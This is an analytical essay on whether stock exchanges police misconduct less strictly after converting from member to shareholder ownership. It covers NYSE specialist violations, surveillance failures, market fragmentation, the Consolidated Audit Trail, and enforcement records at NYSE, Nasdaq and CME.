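Each NYSE stock had a specialist, a dealer who ran its auction and could see customers' orders on a screen. When one customer's buy order matched another's sell order, the specialist had to pair them and stay out of the trade. A specialist could break this rule by interpositioning, which meant buying from one customer at $20.00, selling to the other at $20.05 and keeping five cents a share that belonged to the customers. A specialist could also trade ahead, by filling one of the orders from the specialist firm's own account and leaving the other customer to trade later at a worse price.

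All seven specialist firms did these things between 1999 and 2003, costing customers more than $158 million. In 2004 settlements with the SEC and the exchange, the firms agreed to give up that sum and pay $90 million in penalties. The SEC also brought cases against 20 individual specialists. According to the SEC decision, an SEC judge later found that some of them had broken the exchange's rules but cleared them of fraud.

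The exchange had an automatic system for detecting trading ahead. The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange, Inc* (2005), the order against the exchange itself, explains why it caught so little:

- It ignored customers' orders that had been on the specialist's screen for less than 90 seconds, later 60.
- It ignored trades made when the specialist's quoted spread was below 6.25 cents. The exchange kept this threshold until June 2002, almost a year and a half after the smallest price step had fallen to one cent.
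- Analysts generally checked the alerts for each firm on only one randomly chosen day a month.

Even so, the system produced almost 4,000 alerts from 1999 to 2002. Analysts and their managers estimated that about three-quarters of those they reviewed were likely violations, but they referred only about 200 for investigation. Investigators accepted the firms' explanation that the trades were accidents, although pairing two customers' orders took two keystrokes and trading ahead took several more. Over those four years, the exchange issued six warning letters and 24 fines totaling about $17,500. It fined one firm $1,000 for 30 violations in 1999, after earlier penalties for 28 and 24. Investigators sent none of these cases to the exchange's Enforcement Division.

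The surveillance department had been warned about its failures. In 1996 the exchange's internal auditors recommended drawing on a full week of alerts, and the department agreed but did not make the change until June 2002. In 1999 the auditors warned that a 90-second delay would help self-interested specialists escape detection. In June of that year the SEC sanctioned the exchange for failing to police floor brokers and ordered it to improve its surveillance of everyone on the floor, including specialists. Examiners from another department found 94 instances of trading ahead in one stock on one day in 2001, but the investigators who received the case failed to act promptly.

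Member ownership's role is harder to establish here than at the NASD. The surveillance department could issue fines and refer serious cases for prosecution, and the SEC's order does not describe any committee of members stopping it or find that specialists pressed the staff to be lenient. Floor traders still dominated the membership, according to the SEC Historical Society, and the model of a mutual exchange predicts lax inspection when customers have few other places to trade. But the same facts would fit a badly run department under any owner. The exchange also began to uncover the problem itself, through a 2002 study that found interpositioning across the floor.

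### Grasso's pay and the changes of 2003

The NYSE's board also came under scrutiny over its chairman's pay. In August 2003 the exchange announced a new contract for the chairman, Richard Grasso, and a payout of $139.5 million in accumulated benefits, nearly three times the exchange's net income for that year. Grasso soon gave up a further $48 million that the exchange had promised him, and he resigned in September.

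SEC chairman William Donaldson had asked the exchange that March to meet the governance standards it was proposing for its listed companies. In a letter about the pay package (SEC, 2003), he repeated that self-regulators "must be models of good governance". He addressed the letter to H. Carl McCall, who chaired both the committee that set Grasso's pay and the one reviewing the exchange's governance.

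Directors and Grasso disputed who was to blame. Investment Executive's *NYSE chairman forgoes extra US$48 million in compensation* (2003) reported that Kenneth Langone, a former chairman of the pay committee, said the full board had "unanimously approved" the package. Grasso's spokesman said the pay committee had voted for all of it, according to CBS News. Dan Webb, a lawyer whom the exchange hired to investigate, concluded that between $144.5 million and $156.7 million of Grasso's compensation was excessive, according to Accounting Today's *Grasso's Pay 'Far Beyond Reasonable,' Process Flawed*. JURIST's *NYSE releases report on former heads* (2005) reported that Webb also found that Grasso had too much control over the process and had benefited from personal connections with directors. If Webb was right, the unanimous vote is weak evidence that anyone had checked the amount. New York's attorney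 general, Eliot Spitzer, sued Grasso and Langone.

The members owned the organization that the money came from, and they or their representatives had failed to protect it. The board that approved the pay was also responsible for the exchange's regulatory staff, so the affair matters for supervision even though it does not show that members blocked enforcement.

In November 2003 the exchange proposed a new structure, which the SEC approved. All directors other than the chief executive had to be independent of management, member firms and listed companies. A new chief regulatory officer reported to the board instead of to the exchange's executives, and a committee of directors took charge of the regulatory budget, staffing and pay. The exchange later moved its trading investigators into the Enforcement Division. When the SEC censured the exchange in April 2005, it took these changes into account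 and did not seek a fine, but it required the exchange to set aside $20 million for outside audits of its regulation every two years until 2011.

### Did members have reason to police one another?

In *Changes in the Ownership and Governance of Securities Exchanges*, Steil (2002) rejects the idea that mutual ownership and regulation in the public interest belong together. Trading floors could hold only a limited number of people, so outsiders paid members to trade for them, and members came to earn their living as intermediaries. Steil argues that self-regulation will fail whenever an exchange's duties conflict with its owners' commercial interests, and that these interests are "no less powerful" when the owners are members.

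Nasdaq fits this argument closely. The dealers who profited from wide spreads could veto cases against one another, and the association did not investigate the practice that kept spreads wide. The two cases show that a market without shareholders can neglect its duties for years, but they don't show whether members' or shareholders' interests are stronger.

The opposing view is that members had their own money and reputations at stake. *In Defense of Market Self-Regulation* (Keaveny, 2005) defends self-regulation on the same grounds of expertise and cost that influenced Congress in 1934, and adds that government regulators have their own failings. Members did sometimes act against one another. Around 1900, the Chicago Board of Trade used undercover detectives to catch members involved in bucket shops, which took customers' orders and bet against them without placing the trades on an exchange.

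Bucket shops took business from the exchange, so its members gained by suppressing them. The NASD's campaign against heavy users of its small-order system likewise protected its market makers. Out of self-interest, members enforced the rules vigorously when misconduct hurt other members, but much less when customers bore the losses.

A scandal could still hurt every member by driving customers away or lowering the price of a seat. But that loss was spread over the NYSE's 1,366 seats, while seven specialist firms took an average of more than $22 million each from customers. Specialists therefore had far more reason to resist stricter policing than honest members had to want it.

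Nasdaq traders' concern for their reputation among colleagues worked against customers. One trader told the SEC that, as a junior, he had given in to complaints about narrow spreads because "I wanted to be accepted". Reputation could protect customers only if they could also see the misconduct, but they could not hear the telephone calls or see the specialists' screens.

Steil's argument is about ownership, but both reforms changed who controlled supervision without changing who owned the market. The NYSE removed its members from the board more than two years before it became a shareholder-owned company. Shareholder ownership therefore cannot explain any improvement in its enforcement during those years, and a simple comparison of its record before and after the 2006 listing would mix the effects of the new board with those of the new owners.

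## Competition between exchanges and rules that benefit rivals

The NYSE's market was changing at the same time as its board and owners. In 2004 the exchange still handled roughly 80 percent of trading in the stocks it listed. By 2019 its share was around 20 percent (Yadav 2019, *Oversight Failure in Securities Markets*). The same stocks also traded on about a dozen other exchanges and some 40 private trading systems, known as dark pools because most of them do not publish the orders they hold. When one exchange catches a manipulator, it pays for the whole investigation, but customers of every other venue share the benefit. This free-rider problem arises whether brokers or shareholders own the exchange.

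### Who pays and who gains

An exchange pays for its own surveillance computers, analysts and disciplinary cases, and much of this cost stays the same however many trades it handles. The exchange benefits when investors trust the market and therefore trade more. Unlike trade practice rules, a ban on manipulation gives much of this benefit to rival exchanges, because a stock has nearly the same price on all of them. If someone pushes the price down on one exchange, sellers on all the others also receive too little, so an exchange that stops the manipulator protects them too.

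US law also gives exchanges more regulatory work than it gives dark pools. Exchanges must enforce securities law as well as their own rules, while dark pools need only set rules for conduct on their own systems. A dark pool's only real penalty is to exclude a user, which means losing that user's fees. Because dark pools spend less on supervision, they can undercut the exchanges on price.

### An illustration

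In this hypothetical example, a surveillance unit costs an exchange $3 million a year. The surveillance makes investors trust prices more and trade more, so all venues together earn an extra $10 million in fees, divided in proportion to market share. In the last column, strict enforcement also drives away traders who paid the exchange $1 million a year.

| Exchange's market share | Its extra fees | Rivals' extra fees | Its net return | Its net return if traders leave |
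|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $8.0m | $2.0m | +$5.0m | +$4.0m |
| 50% | $5.0m | $5.0m | +$2.0m | +$1.0m |
| 30% | $3.0m | $7.0m | $0 | −$1.0m |
| 20% | $2.0m | $8.0m | −$1.0m | −$2.0m |
| 12% | $1.2m | $8.8m | −$1.8m | −$2.8m |

In every row, the unit is worth $7 million a year to the venues as a group. An exchange with 80 percent of trading would pay for it even without a legal duty. An exchange with less than 30 percent would lose money on it, and that threshold rises to 40 percent if strictness drives traders away. To recover an extra dollar spent on surveillance, an exchange with an 80 percent share needs that dollar to bring in $1.25 across all venues, while an exchange with a 12 percent share needs it to bring in $8.33.

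If all venues shared the cost in proportion to their market share, the exchange with 12 percent would contribute $360,000 and gain $1.2 million. But each venue would do better still if the others paid and it did not. Yadav therefore expects little voluntary cooperation between venues, even though pooling information would make surveillance cheaper for all of them.

### Traders who can leave

Expulsion was a severe penalty when one exchange handled most of the trading in a stock. It still has some force, because US law lets exchanges refuse a broker that another exchange has expelled. But a trader who dislikes an exchange's questions can send orders to another venue long before a case leads to expulsion.

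The exchange may lose more than the fees on those orders. Many exchanges pay traders to post offers that others can accept, and charge those who accept them a higher fee. This makes the exchange dependent on its busiest traders, who may also buy its fast data feeds and rent space for their computers next to its own. Yadav reports that the main US exchange groups' data and technology revenue grew 62 percent between 2010 and 2015, while their total revenue grew 16 percent.

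A trader who uses several venues also leaves only part of the evidence on each. In one of Yadav's examples, a manipulator places sell orders on an exchange to push a stock's price down, then buys the stock in a dark pool, which bases its prices on the exchange's. When the price recovers, the manipulator sells at a profit. The exchange's records show only the selling and the dark pool's show only the buying, so each set may look normal on its own.

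An exchange could investigate trading on other venues, but it would bear the expense, and dark pools disclose little. It could instead demand better conduct from its own traders and hope that they behave well on other venues too. Yadav doubts that this would work, citing studies which suggest that dark pools attract a different mix of traders, more of whom are less informed. Trouble can also spread from a careless exchange to a careful one, which further reduces the benefit of being careful.

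### Whether investors reward honest exchanges

Yadav's argument assumes that a strict exchange loses business. In *Public and Private Rule Making in Securities Markets*, a paper for the Cato Institute, Mahoney (2003) argues that strict disclosure and governance rules for listed companies should instead help an exchange gain business. A company can threaten to leave a strict exchange, but an exchange that relaxes its rules to keep the company will lose investors, and a listing is worth little without them. Most investors don't need to study enforcement records, because if a few sophisticated ones discover that an exchange is lax, their trades will lower the prices of its stocks, which everyone else can see.

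This reasoning applies better to listing rules than to surveillance of trading. Most companies list on one exchange, so investors can connect poor disclosure with the exchange that tolerated it. But when a stock trades on 50 venues, investors can't tell from a lower price which venue failed to stop a manipulator. The stock's price falls on every venue, so the lax one loses no more than its rivals.

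Investors may also be unable to avoid a venue they distrust. The Order Protection Rule generally prevents a venue from filling an order at a worse price than one displayed elsewhere, so the order may have to go to whichever venue displays the best price. According to Sidley's *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026), the SEC proposed in June to remove this rule. Without it, brokers would have more freedom to avoid a badly policed venue, but they could also use that freedom to favor a venue that suited them.

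Mahoney accepts that an exchange cannot charge everyone who benefits from its rules, but considers this a minor problem. Mahoney compares it to a better breakfast cereal, which also benefits the buyer's family by improving the buyer's mood but is not regulated for that reason. Among the outside beneficiaries, Mahoney looks most closely at the listed company's competitors, who can learn from its disclosures. Rival trading venues were a smaller concern in 2003, when the largest electronic network handled only about 3 percent of trading in NYSE-listed stocks. An exchange could then expect to keep most of the trading that its good rules attracted.

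Mahoney also reports that before the SEC existed, companies on more prestigious exchanges disclosed more than those on lesser ones, and listed companies disclosed more than unlisted ones. Exchanges evidently saw some value in strict standards, though companies already willing to disclose may have chosen the stricter exchanges.

Even so, Mahoney doesn't want to leave enforcement to exchanges. Their main threat against a company is to delist it, which is too harsh for a minor breach and may not deter a company already close to bankruptcy. He proposes that exchanges write most of the rules and the SEC enforce them.

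### The Texas Stock Exchange

In competition for listings, unlike competition for trades, the companies that must obey the rules choose the exchange, much as an AI developer would choose among competing verifiers. The Texas Stock Exchange, which the SEC approved on September 30, 2025, will test how this affects standards. It aims to challenge the NYSE and Nasdaq, which have long dominated US listings. Some supporters hope it will be friendlier to chief executives and resist disclosure rules on the environment and diversity.

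*Let's NMS with Texas*, an article in the *University of Chicago Business Law Review*, describes how a new exchange could relax its standards in industries whose investors can value companies for themselves, and how incumbents might then feel pressure to follow. The NYSE and Nasdaq are already sensitive to losing listings, because managers can easily move a company's shares or list them on a second exchange. Both recently got SEC approval to relax governance requirements that particularly concerned technology companies.

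Several things limit a race to lower standards. Federal laws passed after the scandals of the early 2000s and the 2008 financial crisis set minimum governance standards, and exchanges need the SEC's approval to change their rules. Earlier challengers also won few listings from the two incumbents. The article is explicitly speculative, and the SEC's approval of the new exchange doesn't show which way standards will move.

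Looser enforcement would be harder to detect than looser rules. The article cites evidence that exchanges seldom enforce listing standards rigorously through formal delisting, so an exchange could attract companies by enforcing its rules leniently without changing them. The Texas exchange might affect trading sooner than listings, since traders can switch venues easily.

### Making venues pay for their failures

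Yadav proposes making poor supervision more expensive. US courts have given exchanges broad immunity from lawsuits over their work as regulators. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that this immunity did not cover commercial products such as data feeds, and let investors proceed with a suit against several exchanges. Yadav would go further and make both exchanges and dark pools liable for costly disruptions caused by failures of oversight. An industry fund would compensate investors after a large loss, and Yadav expects this would give venues a reason to share information and police one another.

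In the illustration, a venue with a 12 percent share gains only $1.2 million from surveillance that costs $3 million. If neglecting surveillance also exposed it to an expected $5 million a year in damages, surveillance would be worth its cost. Liability could therefore restore the incentive to conduct it without returning all trading to one exchange.

But a court would have to decide which venue should have caught the misconduct, and the evidence would be split as before. The fund avoids this problem, but if all venues contributed regardless of fault, a careless venue would again share the cost of its failures with its rivals. The fund would therefore need to charge careless venues more.

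### A shared record of every order

Regulators have had more success compelling venues to share evidence. For decades they asked brokers for trading records on paper forms called blue sheets, and an electronic version followed in the late 1980s. These records cover completed trades but not changed or cancelled orders, which investigators need to detect some forms of manipulation. The order record that the NASD had to build after its 1996 settlement filled part of this gap, and FINRA later added data from exchanges that had hired it to do their surveillance. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes combining these sources as slow and prone to error.

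In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build a single system, the Consolidated Audit Trail, which was fully operational by July 2024. Exchanges and brokers report each step of an order, from its origin to its execution or cancellation, and the system links the steps. A code connects each customer's trades across brokers and venues. An investigator could therefore see the manipulator's sales on the exchange alongside the purchases in the dark pool. The SEC removed customers' names from the system over privacy concerns, so investigators must request them separately.

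The exchanges and FINRA jointly own the audit trail, and each has one vote on the committee that runs it. A company that owns several exchanges therefore has several votes, whatever its share of trading or costs. By FINRA's count in October 2025, four exchange groups together held 21 of the 27 votes, enough to pass even decisions that need a two-thirds majority. Brokers pay much of the cost but have only an advisory role.

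The SEC estimated in 2016 that the system would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The initial budget for 2025 was more than $248 million, though savings brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million. Costs rose partly because the system received 154 trillion records in 2024, while the original plan allowed for roughly 14.6 trillion a year. The funding plan that the SEC approved in March 2026 divides the cost of each trade equally among the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange or FINRA. This largely prevents free riding on the data, because every venue's trades contribute. A federal court had struck down an earlier funding order, and the new plan also faces a legal challenge.

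On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the audit trail. Exchanges and brokers would report much the same data directly to the SEC or a body it chose, and Congress would fund the system (Randall (2026), *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). The 29 exchanges and associations now responsible for the audit trail would no longer have to run it, and comments on the plan are due by January 25, 2027 (Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026)). In an August letter to the committee, reproduced in *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, SEC chairman Paul Atkins (2026) wrote that the transition would probably not be complete until late 2027.

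Legis1 reports that Nasdaq, Cboe, FINRA and the trading firm Citadel had all supported public funding earlier in the year. Public funding would spare them a cost they now bear, so their support is weak evidence that surveillance would improve. Nasdaq and Cboe also asked for equal access to the data, which exchanges need to keep policing trades that cross several venues.

An audit trail solves only part of the free-rider problem, no matter who runs the trail. It gives investigators the evidence, but an exchange must still pay analysts to examine that evidence and risk losing a customer if they find misconduct.

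### Separating competition from ownership

Competition and for-profit ownership arrived together partly because competition helped cause exchanges to convert. Mahoney, like Pirrong, traces the non-profit form to conflicts among members over how to divide the profits. Once competition removed those profits, members had less reason to stay non-profit. Exchanges under the most competitive pressure were therefore more likely to convert, so a decline in enforcement after conversion could be due to that pressure rather than the new owners.

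The calculation in the illustration is the same whether brokers or shareholders own the exchange. If brokers owned an exchange with 12 percent of trading, most of the benefit of its surveillance would still go to rivals. But ownership could affect how the exchange responds because, as Reiffen and Robe observed, shareholders gain more directly from budget cuts.

Free riding also cannot explain the worst failures under member ownership. The NYSE overlooked its specialists' misconduct while it still dominated trading in its stocks, and the victims were its own customers. A dominant exchange owned by shareholders can also supervise poorly. Yadav notes that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, a for-profit company whose futures markets were much less fragmented than the stock market, failed to catch the brokerage MF Global mishandling its clients' money.

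Competition can even strengthen enforcement of trade practice rules. In Reiffen and Robe's model, a mutual exchange inspects its brokers more often when customers have better alternatives. Under the free-rider argument, however, competition should weaken enforcement against manipulation across several venues. To separate the effects of ownership and free riding, researchers would need to examine each kind of rule separately. If ownership matters, enforcement against trading ahead should change after conversion, even at exchanges that keep their market share. Enforcement against manipulation should weaken as an exchange loses market share if free riding matters, including at exchanges that brokers still own. The American Stock Exchange would be a useful case because it lost most of its trading while its members still owned it.

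## What enforcement records show after conversion

Reiffen and Robe proposed the most direct test of whether shareholders police more strictly than brokers, which is to compare an exchange's investigations before and after conversion. Two detailed sets of enforcement figures cover company listings in 2019 and futures trading from 2018 to 2024, long after the exchanges converted. A critical history of the NYSE and a statistical study of its trading costs span the conversion, but the statistical study does not measure enforcement. None of these four sources compares enforcement before and after conversion across several exchanges.

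### Listing rules at the NYSE and Nasdaq

A US company must tell investors when its exchange notifies it of a breach of the listing rules or starts to delist it. For *Relational Enforcement of Stock Exchange Rules*, Min and Jin (2021) collected every such disclosure from 2019 and interviewed people in the industry. They describe all 838 disclosures as enforcement actions, but only 526 were notices of a breach or of delisting. Another 239 came from companies leaving an exchange voluntarily, often because of a merger, and 73 reported events such as a return to compliance or a longer deadline.

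| Type of breach | Notices of a breach | Notices of delisting | Share of all notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical requirements, such as a share price of at least $1 | 295 | 84 | 72% |
| Late financial reports | 54 | 10 | 12% |
| Corporate governance | 60 | 1 | 12% |
| Other, such as bankruptcy or unpaid fees | 0 | 22 | 4% |

Exchanges mostly acted on breaches that anyone could see, such as a low share price or a late filing. A computer can detect these, and a company whose share price falls below a dollar may have done nothing wrong. Governance breaches are harder to detect. Of the 61 governance notices, 37 followed a report from the company itself, so the exchanges found at most 24 of the breaches on their own.

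Few breaches led to delisting. The NYSE can allow a company 18 months to comply, while Nasdaq typically allows 180 days. Companies can also appeal. Of the 117 companies that received delisting notices, 41 remained listed. USA Technologies first missed a filing deadline in 2018, then missed others and failed to hold an annual meeting. Nasdaq took sixteen months and heard two appeals before delisting it.

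The exchanges may have been this lenient to keep listing fees, but they also lacked moderate penalties. They could reprimand a company publicly or delist it, but their rules did not provide for fines. They gave only three public reprimands in 2019, all to companies that had issued large blocks of shares without a shareholder vote. Delisting harms the shareholders whom the rules protect, because it makes their shares harder to sell. Mahoney described the same problem in 2003, when the NYSE still belonged to its members, so for-profit ownership may not be the cause.

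### Why companies complied

Min and Jin then checked the boards of the companies in the S&P 1500, an index that covers about 90 percent of the US stock market by value. Exchange rules require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, meaning directors without close ties to the company. They also require independent directors to oversee audits, executive pay and the nomination of new directors. Only ten companies in the index lacked an independent majority, and all ten were exempt because one shareholder or group held most of the votes. Min and Jin found no violations of the committee rules either.

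The contrast between weak enforcement and full compliance is smaller than it first appears. The 526 notices went to listed companies of every size, while the index leaves out the smallest. The board data come from documents that companies prepare for their annual meetings, so they exclude breaches that begin and end between meetings. Boards also decide which of their directors count as independent, relying largely on what those directors report about themselves. The data therefore show that large companies had enough directors whom they called independent.

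Min and Jin explain the compliance by treating a listing as a long relationship in which each side wants to keep the other's goodwill. A company that follows the rules and reports its own mistakes shows that it will protect the exchange's reputation, which gives the exchange more reason to allow it time if it later gets into financial trouble. The exchange can begin with a quiet conversation and become stricter if the company does not cooperate.

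The study considers several other explanations, including that companies adopt independent boards because they think them good practice. Min and Jin tested this on 232 companies with a controlling shareholder, which are exempt from most of the board rules. Of these, 38 percent lacked an independent majority and 71 percent used at least one exemption. Controlling shareholders have particular reasons to avoid independent directors, so other companies might not drop them as often if they were exempt. Still, the difference is strong evidence that the rules affect behavior.

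Another possibility is pressure from Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises large investors on how to vote. It recommends voting against some directors if a company has no separate nominating committee. Nasdaq does not require one, and 58 Nasdaq companies in the index had none, so those companies evidently did not treat the firm's advice as binding.

Public embarrassment is harder to rule out as an explanation for the reports. SEC rules require companies to identify their independent directors, so investors can see if there are too few. Min and Jin argue that a company worried about embarrassment would fix a breach quietly instead of reporting it. But the NYSE requires companies to report breaches and chief executives to certify compliance. A company that stayed silent would break a second rule and put its chief executive at risk, which could explain the reports even if goodwill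 played no part.

The evidence therefore shows more clearly that exchange rules matter than why companies obey them. If goodwill is the reason, companies that report their own breaches should later be treated more leniently than those that do not, but the study does not test this.

Min and Jin also argue that competition need not make exchanges lenient toward weak companies. The NYSE and Nasdaq have similar standards, so a company that fails one exchange's requirements is unlikely to be accepted by the other. The exchanges compete mainly for companies that improve their reputation. But an exchange would least like to offend those same companies, and their governance breaches are among the hardest to detect. Figures from a single year cannot show whether either exchange treated such companies more strictly under its former owners.

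### Disciplinary notices at CME Group

Futures exchanges can fine traders and ban them from the market, so their records show more about how severely a for-profit exchange punishes its customers. The shareholder-owned CME Group runs the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and several other futures exchanges. According to Cornerstone Research's *Trends in CME Disciplinary Notices*, CME Group issued 846 disciplinary notices from 2018 to 2024, not counting duplicates. Penalties came to more than $76 million, including about $55 million in fines, $12 million in restitution and $9 million in profits that offenders had to give up. The group banned traders temporarily in 320 notices and imposed permanent bans or restrictions in 130.

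The most common breach was spoofing, in which a trader places orders and cancels them before anyone can accept them, to give a false impression of supply or demand. Wash trading was also frequent. It means trading with oneself or an associate to make the market look busier than it is. The table shows the seven most common categories, along with market corners, squeezes and false information, which were rare but drew the largest fines.

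| Breach | Notices | Total fines | Average fine per notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | 204 | $12.1m | $59,000 |
| Failure to supervise employees | 153 | $18.8m | $123,000 |
| Wash trading | 144 | $5.5m | $38,000 |
| Failure to provide or keep records | 137 | $10.8m | $79,000 |
| Hampering an investigation | 126 | $9.1m | $72,000 |
| Improper coordination between members | 122 | $7.2m | $59,000 |
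| Breaking position or margin limits | 115 | $6.6m | $57,000 |
| Corners, squeezes and false information | 7 | $4.7m | $667,000 |

About half the notices cited more than one rule, so the same notice and fine can appear in several rows.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the most pessimistic forecast, that an exchange with shareholders would stop disciplining the traders who pay its fees. They do not show that the penalties were large enough to deter misconduct, because the effect of the median fine, $40,000, depends on the profit from the breach and the chance of being caught, which the figures omit. The group demanded the return of profits in only 12 percent of notices, although some offenders may have made no profit.

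The number of notices also changed sharply while the ownership stayed the same.

| Year | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices | 135 | 158 | 137 | 101 | 68 | 125 | 122 |

Notices fell by 57 percent from 2019 to 2022, then rose by 84 percent in a single year. Anyone who compared one year before a conversion with one year after it could mistake a swing this large for the effect of new owners.

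### The old New York Stock Exchange and the new

In *Darkness by Design* (2019), the political economist Walter Mattli argues that the NYSE policed its market much better before 2005 than the competing exchanges did afterward. He attributes the decline mainly to the breakup of trading among many venues. Open Letters Review's *Darkness By Design by Walter Mattli* summarizes his argument that scandals do more damage to a dominant exchange because it is highly visible. The old NYSE therefore had reason to spend money on surveillance and to discipline its specialists.

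Specialists' main duties were to keep the market orderly by buying when prices were falling and selling when they were rising, and to refrain from trading for themselves unless their trades helped balance supply and demand. One former employee told Mattli about a specialist in the 1980s who left his post for eight minutes without properly instructing his assistant. The stock fell 75 cents, and the exchange fined him $50,000.

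In 2008 the NYSE abolished the second duty. Mattli argues that its dealers then became short-term traders who held too few shares to steady the market after a shock. They also favored the stocks of large companies, which reduced trading in those of small ones. He accuses the competing exchanges of giving the fastest traders special order types and better data, and of supervising them poorly. He would prefer trading to return to fewer, larger exchanges, and does not propose much more government regulation.

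The record of the NYSE's last years under member ownership is the strongest objection to this account. According to the SEC, the exchange's staff "routinely ignored scores of likely violations" when its system flagged possible trading ahead. Its fines for these breaches from 1999 to 2002 totaled about $17,500, roughly a third of what one specialist had paid for eight minutes' absence. Everyone on the floor could see a price collapse, but customers could not see a specialist trading ahead of their orders. Mattli's argument that visibility encourages discipline may therefore hold for breaches like the absence but not for trading ahead.

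Some of the changes he criticizes might have happened even if trading had not split among venues. The legal scholars Rauterberg and Mahoney point out that computers made it much cheaper to set up a trading venue and let automated trading firms replace specialists. An exchange that had kept its dominance would still have needed new ways to supervise traders who no longer worked on a trading floor.

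Individual investors have probably gained from the new system, according to Axios' *Why monopolies may be positive for exchanges* (2019), which finds Mattli's thesis compelling. The article identifies large institutions as the main losers, because no single exchange now has enough trading to absorb their biggest orders.

Axios cites CME Group as a modern example of a dominant exchange with good reason to police itself. In October 2019, *Vanity Fair* suggested that traders had profited from advance knowledge of political news by trading an S&P 500 futures contract. CME, the only exchange that trades the contract, said that it monitored the market and that the allegations were false. Axios considered the matter settled because CME could see every trade. But CME stood to lose if the allegations were true, so its denial is weak evidence of good supervision. The example does show that an exchange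 with shareholders can still dominate its market, and that Mattli's argument concerns competition more than ownership.

### Trading costs before and after conversion

The law professor Stephen Diamond and the economist Jennifer Kuan assign a central role to the owners. They argue that the NYSE's most powerful members were underwriters, the banks that sell companies' new shares to investors. Underwriters wanted narrow spreads because investors pay more for shares they can later trade cheaply, whereas Nasdaq belonged to dealers who profited from wide spreads. On this view, the NYSE's conversion should have made trading worse for investors, while Nasdaq's should have changed little.

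In *Institutional Design and Market Efficiency*, Diamond and Kuan (2011) tested this with data on all common stocks on the NYSE and Nasdaq from one day a month between 1995 and 2008, using Nasdaq stocks as the comparison group. An event that widened spreads equally on both exchanges would not change the difference between their spreads, so a change in that difference might reveal the effect of the NYSE's conversion.

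Before the conversion, NYSE stocks had lower spreads than Nasdaq stocks. Afterward, NYSE spreads rose relative to Nasdaq spreads, and the two converged. This matched the prediction, but the study measured spreads by subtracting each day's lowest bid from its highest asking price and dividing by the closing price. That figure rises whenever a stock's price moves a lot during the day, even if each trade still costs little.

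When spreads were measured from closing prices, however, NYSE stocks did not have lower spreads than Nasdaq stocks, and their spreads did not rise after the conversion. Diamond and Kuan argue that trading in NYSE stocks returned to the exchange's floor late in the day, where the old rules still worked. This could explain why closing spreads did not rise, but if those rules had made trading cheaper, closing spreads should have been lower than Nasdaq's before the conversion.

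The period after conversion was also unusual. The 2008 financial crisis hit the large banks listed on the NYSE especially hard, and Regulation NMS, a set of SEC rules, helped move trading away from the exchange's floor. Diamond and Kuan think members agreed to convert because these rules were about to end their control over trading. If so, the rules caused both the conversion and the wider spreads, and it would be a mistake to blame the new owners.

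A later study, *Are the stock markets “rigged”?* (Diamond and Kuan, 2017), better isolates the effect of the rules. Under the old system, a broker could not bypass a better price on the NYSE's floor. Regulation NMS protected only prices that a computer could accept immediately, so brokers could trade elsewhere at a worse price. The study examined 222 heavily traded NYSE stocks for 30 trading days before and after the change took effect on July 9, 2007. It calculated separate spreads for each stock's trades on the NYSE and on Nasdaq, which avoids comparing different companies.

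Spreads on Nasdaq widened relative to those on the NYSE by 0.033 cents per share, or about 6 percent of the average spread. On 10,000 shares, that is $3.30. Because both exchanges were already for-profit companies, the result measures the effect of the rule change, not of conversion. Diamond and Kuan attribute the difference to the earlier owners, who designed trading systems that remained in use after conversion.

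Diamond and Kuan's account also depends on underwriters having controlled the old NYSE, but the SEC Historical Society describes floor traders as the dominant members. The specialists' $158 million in gains at customers' expense is also hard to reconcile with an exchange run to keep trading costs low. Diamond and Kuan expected enforcement to weaken under shareholder ownership, to the level they associated with Nasdaq, but neither study includes data on enforcement.

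### SEC orders against for-profit exchanges

The SEC has penalized several for-profit exchanges, and its 2013 order against the Chicago Board Options Exchange is the most relevant to how exchanges police their members. The exchange had failed to enforce a rule on short selling, the sale of borrowed shares, against a brokerage whose customers were not delivering shares on time. In 2008 it had moved surveillance under this rule to a department whose staff lacked a basic understanding of it, and afterward it brought no cases under the rule based on its own surveillance or outside complaints. When the SEC investigated the brokerage, exchange staff helped edit the firm's written defense and added inaccurate information. The exchange agreed to pay $6 million, the SEC's first fine against an exchange for failures of regulatory oversight.

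The surveillance failure at the Chicago Board Options Exchange began while its members still owned it, before it converted in June 2010. The case otherwise fits the fear that a for-profit exchange will shield its customers from enforcement.

Most of the SEC's other large penalties concerned how exchanges ran their own businesses.

| Date | Exchange | Penalty | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | NYSE | $5 million | Sent market data to paying customers before the public feed received it |
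| May 2013 | Nasdaq | $10 million | Mishandled the start of trading in Facebook's shares, leaving more than 30,000 orders stuck for over two hours |
| May 2014 | NYSE and two affiliated exchanges | $4.5 million | Ran parts of their business without the required rules or contrary to them |
| January 2015 | EDGA and EDGX | $14 million | Gave some traders, including high-speed firms, fuller information about how certain orders worked |
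| March 2018 | NYSE and two affiliated exchanges | $14 million | Several failures, including a mistaken trading halt and inadequate backup systems |

The 2012 and 2015 cases suggest that an exchange that sells data and technology may favor the customers who buy the most, even if it disciplines brokers who cheat. The model of brokers and inspections leaves out this danger. The other cases could have resulted from carelessness under any owner.

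These fines reflect a change in the SEC's practice and do not show that exchanges behaved worse after converting. The SEC's 2012 penalty against the NYSE was the first it had imposed on any exchange. It did not fine the NASD in 1996 or the NYSE in 2005, when they were still mutuals, although both had neglected serious misconduct for years.

### What a change in the number of cases can mean

An exchange's own case numbers are just as hard to interpret, because they depend on both the amount of misconduct and the share of it that the exchange detects. Suppose traders break a rule 1,000 times a year and the exchange detects 10 percent of the breaches, which gives it 100 cases. If it detects 30 percent and breaches fall to 500, it has 150 cases. If it detects 60 percent and breaches fall to 100, it has 60 cases. The exchange becomes stricter at each step, but the number of cases rises and then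 falls.

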